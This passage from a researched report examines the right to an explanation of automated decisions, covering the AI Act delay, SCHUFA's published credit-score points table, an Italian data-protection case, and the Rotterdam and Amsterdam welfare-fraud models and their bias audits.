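Companies were due to comply with the AI Act's main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed that date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament and Council explained in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that supervise and assess AI systems, and that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

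The start date of Article 86 is less certain. The requirements for high-risk systems are in Chapter III of the act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the new timetable delays only Chapter III, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III. A company could argue that no system qualifies until those rules apply. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 should expect that objection.

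The delay does not affect the other two rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended act leaves the GDPR and EU consumer protection law in place. Someone refused a loan can use those two rights now, while a job candidate whom a recruiter rejected on an AI system's recommendation may have to wait.

### Whether the right is a "regulatory fiction"

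Critics doubt that the available methods can provide the explanations these laws require. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed the research that tries to connect the law with explanation methods and, according to SmarterArticles, found that most of it fails.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the AI Act's provisions into three properties of an explanation method (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and ranks methods by how well they match. The ranking can help a company rule out poor methods. But the Court's test under the GDPR is whether a person can understand and contest a decision, which depends on the person as well as the method. CK, for example, could receive a faithful, robust and short list of Shapley values and still not understand it.

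Górski goes further and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that companies formally comply while consumers learn nothing they can use. He separates how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge has to connect the facts to the law in an argument that others can examine, but she doesn't have to report which neurons fired while she was deciding. If she relies on an expert witness, she also has to do more than note the expert's conclusion. Górski likewise wants a bank that relies on a credit score to set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and the reasoning that leads from them to the refusal.

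He is right that an account of the calculation is incomplete, because even the full loan formula does not give the reasons for its weights. Without those reasons, the applicant can dispute her data but can hardly dispute the standard. European guidelines on automated decisions already recommend some of what he asks for, including an explanation of why a company considers each category of data relevant. Górski adds that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification.

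His evidence for the word "fiction" is weaker. In the studies he cites, including his own, lawyers struggled with passages of text in which a program had highlighted the most influential parts, and tax lawyers found technical explanations unlike anything they normally work with. None of those studies tested explanations of credit scores on refused borrowers, and Górski adds no new experiment. He also leaves out the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, although he published more than a year after it. Much of what he objects to, such as handing consumers formulas they cannot follow, already falls short of the Court's standard. He may have identified poor compliance, but to show this he would need to examine the explanations lenders actually send.

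The applicant also needs the justification to be faithful to the calculation, and one written separately, as Górski proposes, can be persuasive but false. He suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of technical methods, with logical rules as a safeguard, but he acknowledges that such models invent facts, as one did in the mortgage experiment described earlier. A lender that sent out an invented reason would breach its duty to explain what it actually applied, and the applicant would probably not notice.

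### Who decided, and who holds the file

A refused applicant can ask for any of this only if she knows whom to ask. On 7 October 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued two decisions about a loan that a customer had requested through the postal company Poste Italiane, where she worked. The lender was Deutsche Bank. Kerry Thornhill describes the decisions in Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026).

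The applicant complained that when the bank refused her loan, it entered her existing financial commitments and net income in a platform it shared with Poste. Poste staff who handled loan files and anyone who used a particular post-office director's computer could read the entry. The bank told the Garante that applicants receive only the outcome, through Poste, and not the credit analysis. The bank could use a free-text field to tell Poste why it had refused someone, so that Poste could explain the refusal. Some of her colleagues could therefore have read more detailed reasons for her refusal than the bank gave its applicants.

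The companies' agreements described each as processing data on the other's behalf. But the Garante found that they were independent controllers, each responsible for its own use of the data, and that they should have told her in their privacy notices that each would receive her data. It fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000, and gave the bank six months to correct its notice.

The Garante did not find that the decision was automated, and did not consider whether the applicant had received adequate reasons or had a right to the credit analysis. Its decisions therefore establish nothing about the right to an explanation. But they show how an applicant could fail to use that right if a notice names only the intermediary, because she would send her request to a company that did not make the decision and may hold only part of the file.

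CK had an easier start because she knew that the operator had relied on Dun & Bradstreet. The Italian applicant's case also shows that a request can come too late. She had asked for her data to be erased, and both companies erased it during the investigation. That protects her privacy, but if she later wanted to contest the refusal, the companies might no longer have the figures the bank used.

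## SCHUFA's move from a secret score to a published points table

CK could not check Dun & Bradstreet's explanation because she did not have the formula behind her score. Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, now publishes the points behind its main score. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, and about 11,000 businesses, including banks, shops and phone companies, can consult it about a customer. SCHUFA changed how it calculates the score on 17 March 2026, according to *The new SCHUFA score*, a guide from the bank BBVA. The new score adds up points for twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999.

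### The scores before 2026

SCHUFA's previous generation of scores dated from 2016. Blasek (2025) counts more than 250 criteria behind six scores for different industries. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) counts about 100, which may refer to a single score. SCHUFA calculated each score by comparing a person's data with groups of people who had had similar data in the past. The score was a percentage, the estimated probability that the person would meet their obligations.

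People who asked SCHUFA about their scores received little they could check. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes letters SCHUFA sent in 2023 that listed the stored data, the scores companies had received in the past year, and a risk rating for each broad type of data, such as "credit use" or "length of credit history". The letters did not show how SCHUFA had arrived at the ratings or combined them. One type, "general data", included date of birth and gender. SCHUFA and the recipients still dispute how much each type counted.

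In 2022 SCHUFA put a simulator online that used 1,800 combinations of answers to show how the main factors affect a score. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said this made the scoring principle comprehensible for the first time. Basic Thinking (2022) reported that the formula stayed secret, officially to prevent manipulation. The simulator was therefore close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed in 2017.

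SCHUFA says it went further in 2026 mainly because consumers had changed their habits since 2016, for example by taking out more small loans and using comparison sites, and because they wanted more control over their data. The new score uses points instead of percentages. PwC Legal warns that the two scales are not comparable, so an old score of 98.5% does not become 985 points.

### Twelve criteria

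The new score is a scorecard of the kind American lenders have long used. The table applies it to the applicant from the loan example, with some invented details about her accounts. It shows only the main steps, and several criteria have intermediate ones. The points come from SCHUFA's own descriptions, except those for credit lines, new instalment loans and remaining terms, which Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, took from SCHUFA's website.

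| Criterion | Points | The applicant | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None 264; just settled 100; settled one year ago 135; two years ago 152; still open: no score | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | Under 3 months 0; 3 months 3; 1 year 12; 4 years 23; 10 years 49; 20 years 69; no contract 18 | 10 years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | Under 6 months 0; 6 months 14; 1 year 23; 5 years 59; 10 years 74; 15 years 81; no card 24 | 5 years | 59 |
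| Time at current address | Under 7 months 0; 7 months 6; 10 years 63; 15 years 75; 20 years 94 | 1 year | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | Under 1 year 0; over 2 years 36; no credit line 36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | None 117; one 82; two 44; three or more 0 | One | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | None or one 99; two 71; three 40; four or more 0 | Two | 71 |
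| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | None 66; three or more 0 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | No loan or up to 3 years 61; over 6 years 0 | 2 years | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | Open or badly settled 0; no loan 9; repaid 19 | Open | 0 |
| Property loan, or guarantee for one | No 0; yes 55 | No | 0 |
| Identity check reported | No 0; yes 38 | Yes | 38 |
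| Total | 100 to 999 | | 732 |

She has lived at her address for a year but gets the points for seven months, because SCHUFA waits another 30 days after a full year before moving anyone up. SCHUFA counts how recently she borrowed and how long she will be repaying, but not how much she owes or her income of 30,000. Banks often check income and spending themselves.

The maximum points for each row are a poor guide to how much it can separate people's scores. Payment defaults have by far the highest maximum, but everyone with a score gets at least 100 points for them, so a settled default takes away at most 164. The two rows for inquiries can together take away 216. Someone who applies for many accounts and often buys on account can therefore lose more points than someone who has just settled a default. An unpaid default is worse, since SCHUFA then gives the company no score and reports the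 default instead. SCHUFA says it has cut the weight of inquiries from 40 percent in the old bank score to about 20 percent, which fits the 216 points out of 999.

### What the applicant can do with the table

She can add up the points herself. If her score is not 732, either SCHUFA holds different data about her or it has not followed its own table, and the row where the points differ shows her where to look. She can check the calculation without an expert, a court or the kind of cryptographic proof that Kroll and colleagues designed for secret formulas.

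Suppose she has lived at her address for ten years but SCHUFA has recorded the wrong date. She would see 6 points where she expected 63, and could work out that the error was lowering her score by 57 points. The letters of 2023 would have shown her only a rating for a whole type of data. The table would not help her get the date corrected, though, and some corrections also depend on someone else. Jäger explains that if she has paid an old bill but her file does not show it, the creditor has to notify SCHUFA. Until then the default counts as open and she has no score.

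She can also read counterfactuals from the table. If she had just settled a default, she would have 100 points in the first row instead of 264, and a total of 568. If nothing else changed, her score would rise to 603 after a year and 620 after two. Most of the recovery would come after three years, when SCHUFA deletes the entry and her score would return to 732.

The same works for improvements. The top band starts at 776 according to Expatica, so she needs 44 more points. She could get there in several ways:

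- by letting both an account inquiry and a non-bank inquiry pass out of the 12-month window (+35 and +28, for 795)
- by repaying her loan and waiting for the account inquiry to pass (+19 and +35, for 786)
- by taking out a mortgage, or guaranteeing someone else's (+55, for 787)
- by staying where she is until she has been there for ten years (+57, for 789)

She can find these without a search algorithm or distance measure. SCHUFA therefore cannot choose which ones she sees, whereas a lender could under the 2017 proposal.

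The table does not show how one change causes another, although a reader can often work this out. For example, someone with a bank account, no credit card and no recent inquiries has 24 + 117 = 141 points in the two relevant rows. If he gets his first card, he drops to 0 + 82 = 82. Once the card is a year old and the application no longer counts, he has 23 + 117 = 140, one point less than if he had never applied. He benefits from the card only later, and by its fifth year he has gained 35 points.

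A person's score can also rise without them becoming more able to repay a loan. An unused credit card, for example, earns more points as it ages. This is what König and colleagues call acceptance without improvement, and SCHUFA had kept its formula secret partly to prevent it. But the table is harder to game than it looks, because so many of the points come with time.

If a debt collector asks SCHUFA about someone in preparation for reporting a default, the inquiry lowers that person's score for 12 months. SCHUFA's description of the payment criterion does not include the number of points deducted.

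### Why a criterion counts

The points table shows how much each criterion counts, and SCHUFA gives a short reason why. It says that people who have lived at an address only briefly are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. People with mortgages default less often, which SCHUFA attributes to the bank's thorough checks and the stable finances a mortgage usually requires. SCHUFA treats a credit card as a sign of the bank's trust, but it takes time to see whether the holder uses it responsibly. Having no card earns 24 points because there is no credit risk, so a new cardholder scores lower than someone without a card for the first year or so.

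These reasons are plausible, but SCHUFA does not state how much more often recent movers default, or whether they still do when their payment records are as good as other people's. The applicant could dispute the date SCHUFA holds for her address, but without those figures she has no evidence to dispute the 57-point difference between seven months and ten years at an address.

The missing figures matter most for young people. SCHUFA says age and gender do not enter the score, but age still affects it indirectly because young people cannot have held a bank contract for long. For example, a 22-year-old might have opened his first account with an overdraft at 18 and moved house a year ago. With no card, loans, defaults or inquiries, he would get 743 points, 33 short of the top band, although he has done nothing a lender would normally hold against him. SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people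 aged 18 to 25 have a score it classes as "good" or "excellent", and that a score can improve quickly.

The change may have reduced predictive accuracy, because twelve criteria with fixed points cannot reflect every pattern that a model with many more inputs might find. Whether simple models have to be less accurate is disputed in general, and SCHUFA does not appear to have published a comparison for its own scores. Such a comparison would use both methods to score a group of people whose later payments are known, then measure how often each method ranked those who defaulted below those who paid. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the secret score made better predictions or how the change affects lenders.

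### Complaints in the first three months

The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) published *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, an analysis of complaints about the new score, on 18 June 2026. It draws on cases that local consumer advice centres wrote up between March and May. Advisers write up cases they find particularly notable, and vzbv states that these cannot show how often the problems occur, either among people seeking advice or in the population. The analysis does show what kinds of problems arose, which is useful for a system only three months old.

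Some people reported that their rating had fallen from "excellent" to "good" or "acceptable" although their finances had not changed. One man complained that his rating dropped sharply under the new system a day after the old one had raised it. Confusion between the two scales explains only part of this, since the verbal ratings fell as well. The published table explains the new score, but people cannot use it to work out why their rating fell, because that also depends on the old formula, which remains secret.

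Another man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, and was outraged by a score of 695. The table explains how this could happen, since savings earn no points, but he might well object that leaving out savings is exactly what is wrong with it.

His complaint, like several others, was about the criteria more than the arithmetic. People asked why switching to a cheaper bank should lose them points, or why a shop's inquiry should count when they had paid the bill on time. One man, who must have known that his address counted, asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" The 22-year-old complainant objected that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances of his age as risks. vzbv lists these complaints under a lack of transparency and fairness, but these people understood the rules and rejected them. More explanation of the calculation would not satisfy them, though default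 rates for each criterion might.

Others asked SCHUFA to explain their scores and received only general information about the method, or no answer. One person found a date for his address that he considered wrong, the kind of error the table helps to expose. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he sent an official certificate of residence at his own expense, and did not tell him where the date had come from. When another person asked for a review, SCHUFA said only that the score was correct and could not be changed. These are the complainants' accounts, and vzbv did not report SCHUFA's side of each case.

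SCHUFA has said it is working on a solution for customers who switch accounts. The difficulty comes partly from data protection law. After a customer closes an account, SCHUFA may not be allowed to keep using the old contract indefinitely. This privacy protection can remove evidence in the customer's favour, making someone who has banked reliably for twenty years look new to banking.

### Which score the lender used

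Even someone who understands and accepts all twelve criteria may not know how they contributed to a refusal. SCHUFA supplies the score, and each company decides how to use it. The table contains no threshold, and 732 points might be enough for a phone contract but too few for a large loan.

A company that refuses an applicant may not have used the new score, in which case the points table does not explain the refusal. When the new score started, only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business customers were due to use it. Half were expected to use it by the end of 2026, and banks have until 2028 to change over. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia told Jäger that it was therefore unclear which score a company would use in the meantime.

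In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also sells assessments outside the new system. According to Hesse's summary of their investigation, banks have been able to buy a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025, and request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also get data from a pool of 40 further criteria. vzbv and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that consumers cannot follow these assessments as they can those in the new system.

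SCHUFA denied breaking a promise. It said that it had never announced there would be only one score, and that the new score would replace the six industry scores by the end of 2028. That is a fair reply, but SCHUFA also advertises that people and companies now see the same score for the first time, which would mislead someone refused a mortgage on the basis of the separate score. The extra products also suggest that some lenders find twelve criteria too few for their purposes, although this is weak evidence about accuracy, since mortgages may call for different data.

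### When SCHUFA has to explain a score

SCHUFA chose to publish its table. What the law requires of it for other scores depends mainly on two sets of court rulings.

For years, banks referred refused applicants to SCHUFA, which replied that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision. This left a gap under the GDPR, because the bank did not know SCHUFA's formula and so could not explain the score. The Court of Justice closed the gap on 7 December 2023 in its SCHUFA ruling (Case C-634/21), which held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a company relies decisively on it to agree or refuse a contract. In such cases, the applicant can demand an explanation from SCHUFA.

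That left the applicant to prove that the score was decisive, even though she could not see how the bank made its decision.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on this on 21 October 2026, in four cases brought by people who had received SCHUFA's letters in 2023. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ruled in their favour a year earlier. SCHUFA appealed, and in all four cases the federal court set aside the parts of the judgments that went against the company and sent them back to Dresden. The claimants also have to reword two of their requests, which the court found too vague.

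The written reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. According to Rijo, the court rejected the general argument that explaining how SCHUFA weighs its data would give away a protected algorithm. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The Dresden court now has to examine whether each score was decisive. The federal court also named six regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

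The lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that if a company refuses an applicant immediately after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a court may presume that the score was the reason. The applicant then has to show only the inquiry, which appears in her SCHUFA file, and the refusal that followed it.

Hubrig still criticises the right to the weightings because it arises only once a person has suffered a concrete disadvantage. Someone who wants to understand their score before applying for a flat cannot claim it, and in Hubrig's view the court has reduced a right of self-determination to a way of limiting damage afterwards. The judgments fit her description, and even raise doubts about whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers the old "base score", which SCHUFA calculated only for consumers themselves. The practical loss is smaller for the new score,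 because anyone can look up its weightings in advance, but considerable for the mortgage score and the old industry scores, which many banks will go on using until 2028.

### Section 37a

Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, came into force on 20 November 2026, a month after the judgments. It is part of the German law implementing the Consumer Credit Directive. vzbv describes it as the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring in Germany, with rules on transparency and the data agencies may use. People will still enforce their individual rights under the GDPR.

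*Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) reports that since that date SCHUFA has had to disclose the factors that most influence its score. An earlier draft, which lapsed before parliament could pass it, gives an idea of the thinking behind the section. According to Blasek, it would have required agencies to state in plain language which personal data they had used, how they weighted the most influential criteria, how much the score could predict, and who had received the score.

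"What influences the score most" can mean different things, as American lenders found with their reason codes. Of the loan applicant's 732 points, the most, 264, come from her clean payment record. She loses the most points relative to the maximum, 88, because of her short time at her address. If the agency told her only about her payment record, it would be accurate but give her nothing to act on. The published table lets her find both. For a score without a published table, she would have to rely on the agency's choice of what to tell her. In June, vzbv had asked whether the new rules would even cover every external score.

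## Two Dutch welfare-fraud models opened to outside inspection

SCHUFA published the points behind its score but not the default rates that would justify them. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained almost every part of a secret scoring system, one at a time, so the case shows what an outsider can learn from each part. Amsterdam then built a similar system that people could read from the start and let the same journalists examine it.

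Both cities wanted a model to pick out welfare cases for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, though a high score did not by itself take away anyone's benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes a Rotterdam mother whose home was visited by investigators who went through her laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.

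### Rotterdam, one part at a time

Rotterdam began using its model in 2017. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over in 2018. The model gave each of about 30,000 welfare recipients a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-scoring recipients each year. The city stopped using the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data might produce biased results.

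The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years collecting the material for its audit. It sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, according to *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code.

In August 2021 the alderman responsible for welfare published a letter listing the model's 315 inputs and how heavily it relied on each, with the most important set at 100. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of it. Age scores 100, the length of a person's current relationship 12.44, a mother's age at the birth of her first child 11.17, the number of children 10.85 and being a woman 9.90. Another 54 inputs recorded caseworkers' judgements, such as how well someone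 could persuade others.

Van Schie and her co-authors argue that the city could have found the bias from such a list before running the model, by comparing the inputs with the long history of official suspicion towards single and migrant mothers. The list does show that the city was using facts about motherhood with no obvious bearing on entitlement to benefits. But the importance figures have no plus or minus sign, so they show that the model used sex but not whether being a woman raised or lowered the score.

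Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* explains that by December 2021 the journalists also had the source code and technical documentation, but not the training data. The code showed that the city used gradient boosting with 500 decision trees. It also contained a script to check whether the model flagged people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status too often. The city confirmed that it had never run this script, although an official said it had run similar tests.

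Some inputs lost their meaning when they were encoded for the model. The system recorded a 1 if a caseworker wrote anything in a comment field and a 0 if the field was blank. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their notes.

In the city's evaluations, the model did only 50 percent better than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called this "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh. When Rotterdam investigated people at random, it found a violation in about 21 cases out of 100. If the model's advantage held for all recipients, it would find about 32, and the city would still investigate about 68 people without finding a violation. These violations include honest mistakes.

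The journalists still couldn't calculate anyone's score from this material because, as with Twitter's release, it didn't include the fitted model. Rotterdam handed over the model file in autumn 2022, when it faced possible court action. The journalists could then run the model on any person they described.

Rotterdam refused to release the model's training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. The file with the charts turned out to contain the underlying records, without names or postcodes. The city later said that "this should not have happened". The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out that the public got a full picture of how the model worked only six years after its introduction, and only through this stroke of luck.

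The records covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated. Only 52 were under 27, when about 880 would have matched that group's share of welfare recipients. Yet the model relied on age more than any other input and gave young people the highest scores. Inspecting the model file alone could not have exposed this weakness, because the model produces a score for a 25-year-old just as it does for anyone else.

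The records were also a poor sample because the city had chosen some people at random, others after anonymous tips, and others in campaigns against one group, such as young men in a particular neighbourhood. If tips uncovered more violations than random checks, and a larger share of the women than of the men were chosen because of tips, the model would learn to associate women with fraud even if both sexes broke the rules equally often.

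The city never gave the journalists the labels, which recorded who had broken a rule. They could show that the model gave women higher scores than men, but not whether investigators had found more violations among women.

### Changing one trait at a time

Lighthouse Reports used the model and the records to run two kinds of test for every input. The simpler one compared real groups, such as the women and the men in the training data. For the other, the journalists made copies of the whole dataset and gave everyone in a copy the same value for one trait. For example, all 12,707 people were women in one copy and men in another. The journalists scored both copies and compared the results, so each person served as their own control.

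| Group | Comparing real groups | Changing only this trait |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Score 0.01 higher than men on average | Score almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents | 1.7 times their expected share of the high-risk group | 1.09 times, with one child |
| People who have not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk as those who have | More than 1.5 times as likely |

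High-risk here means the top tenth of scores. Most of the gap for parents disappeared in the second test, so it came largely from other things parents have in common, such as a past relationship. The gap for women grew. When only sex differed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. Being a woman raised the score, but women's other characteristics partly cancelled this out, so an auditor who saw only the scores of real people would have underestimated the effect of sex.

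About 20 inputs were about language. When the journalists set every input on proficiency in Dutch to "poor" for everyone, the model rated 2.22 times as many people high-risk as when those inputs were all "good". The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam eventually accepted that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, though it noted that some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly.

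The journalists then built whole profiles, beginning with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000. Higher numbers meant higher risk, and an investigation became likely above 27,000. Changing his sex to female added 4,542 places. Two children then added 2,134, the recent end of a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. The last change took the profile past 27,000, to 28,717. A second profile, of an Arabic-speaking migrant who shared a flat and whose caseworker doubted he would find work, ranked almost the same.

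These figures are approximate. The city did not supply the real ranking, so the journalists simulated 30,000 scores from an average and a spread that the city gave them. The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps. In a decision tree, men and women can follow different branches and face different questions, so the 4,542 places are the effect of sex for this particular man, before any other changes.

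The invented people also had to be possible. For example, a parent must have at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the code and data and followed them when they changed a trait, but they may still have created some unlikely people, such as pensioners with toddlers.

Anyone can now run the model through a public website. The artist who built the site explains in *Rotterdam Risk Scores* that he wanted to show how complicated the system was instead of simplifying it. The site can print the reasons for a score as text. One such text lists more than a hundred conditions, including that the number of outgoing emails is more than 11.5, before giving a score of 0.6661. The explanation is faithful to the model but of no use to the person concerned, because the model Rotterdam had kept secret is too complex to follow even when it is public.

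### How Amsterdam's glass box works

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 to replace the caseworker who decides which new welfare applications need an investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases.

Smart Check used 15 inputs instead of 315. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) lists some of them, including whether the applicant had applied for or received benefits before, their total assets, and how many addresses they had on file. All 15 came from data about housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

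The model itself was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model adds up one contribution for each input:

total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

- b is a starting value, the same for everyone.
- x₁ is the applicant's value for the first input, such as her assets.
- f₁ is a curve that gives the contribution of every possible value of that input. The program learns its shape from the training data.

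The model can also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, and each of these terms is a grid instead of a curve. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The loan formula has the same structure, except that each of its curves is a straight line. In SCHUFA's points table, each curve is a series of steps.

The program starts with every curve flat. It takes one input, such as assets, and finds the few ranges that best account for the errors in its current predictions. It then adjusts the assets curve slightly to reduce those errors. It does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, using the errors that remain, and repeats the whole cycle, often thousands of times. The adjustments are small so that the first input's curve doesn't absorb an effect that belongs to a later input. Once the curves have settled, the program can look for the pairs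 of inputs that would most reduce the remaining errors.

Every correction involves one input, so the program can add up the corrections for assets and plot them as a single curve. Rotterdam's model also used boosting, but each of its trees could apply up to nine tests to different inputs. The effect of sex was spread over many trees and depended on the results of other tests, so the journalists had to find it by experiment.

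Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −0.30 and that an applicant gets +0.25 for earlier benefits, +0.40 for her assets, +0.10 for her addresses and −0.15 for everything else. Her total is 0.30 and her score is 0.57. Amsterdam flagged applications above 0.56, so the model would flag hers. A caseworker could see that her assets put her over the threshold, because without that contribution she would have scored 0.48.

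Like the weights in the loan formula, however, the curves do not show the reasons behind them. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and admitted that staff had interpreted the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect some group, the curves could reproduce that bias and still be just as easy to read.

### The bias tests and the pilot

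Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results in enough detail to show how much the conclusions depend on the choice of measure.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
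| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

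The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But a model that is equal on that measure cannot also be equal on the third. The figures imply that about 53 in 100 Dutch applicants and 40 in 100 non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 14 in 100 applicants from each group, that would be 26 percent of the Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation and 35 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not. Lighthouse Reports says that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. The arithmetic supports only the weaker claim that an imperfect model cannot be equal on every measure when the groups differ in this way.

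By the city's measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few operators of such systems do, and found that the caseworkers, unlike the model, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse among cases that had not merited investigation. The model was not given nationality, but some of its inputs correlated with it, and the new weights weakened the link between those inputs and suspicion. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities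 almost vanished. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had already got the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women. The later audit could not check for this because its figures covered one characteristic at a time.

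In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications over several months. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications worth investigating. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The journalists also found that it wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked. Reweighting seems to have widened that gap.

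The training data probably explains one of these failures. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A model trained on so many problem cases will flag too many people, and a higher threshold could have corrected this.

The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 160 of the women and 131 of the men, a difference of 22 percent. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time. More data might have settled the question, and the project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing.

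It is also unclear how the model compared with people during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, though it had found in its own analysis that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

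### Rudin's case for readable models

Amsterdam's choice of model was in line with a well-known argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she objected to deploying a black box and adding post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong for some people, who cannot tell that they are among them. Rudin also thought that complicated models make unnoticed data-entry mistakes more likely, which seems plausible for a model with 315 inputs.

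Rudin called the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of data in which each column means something. She was answering the common objection that readable models are less accurate, so requiring them would cause more wrong decisions. Her example was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. On records from one Florida county, a three-line rule did about as well as COMPAS. The rule predicted a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

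Caruana, Lou and colleagues had given a stronger demonstration in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with a forerunner of the model Amsterdam used. The earlier model predicted pneumonia deaths at least as well as a random forest did. Its curves also showed that it had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk, an error that doctors could then remove. Asthma patients in the data had survived more often because hospitals gave them intensive care, so a hospital that relied on the uncorrected model might have sent home the people who most needed treatment.

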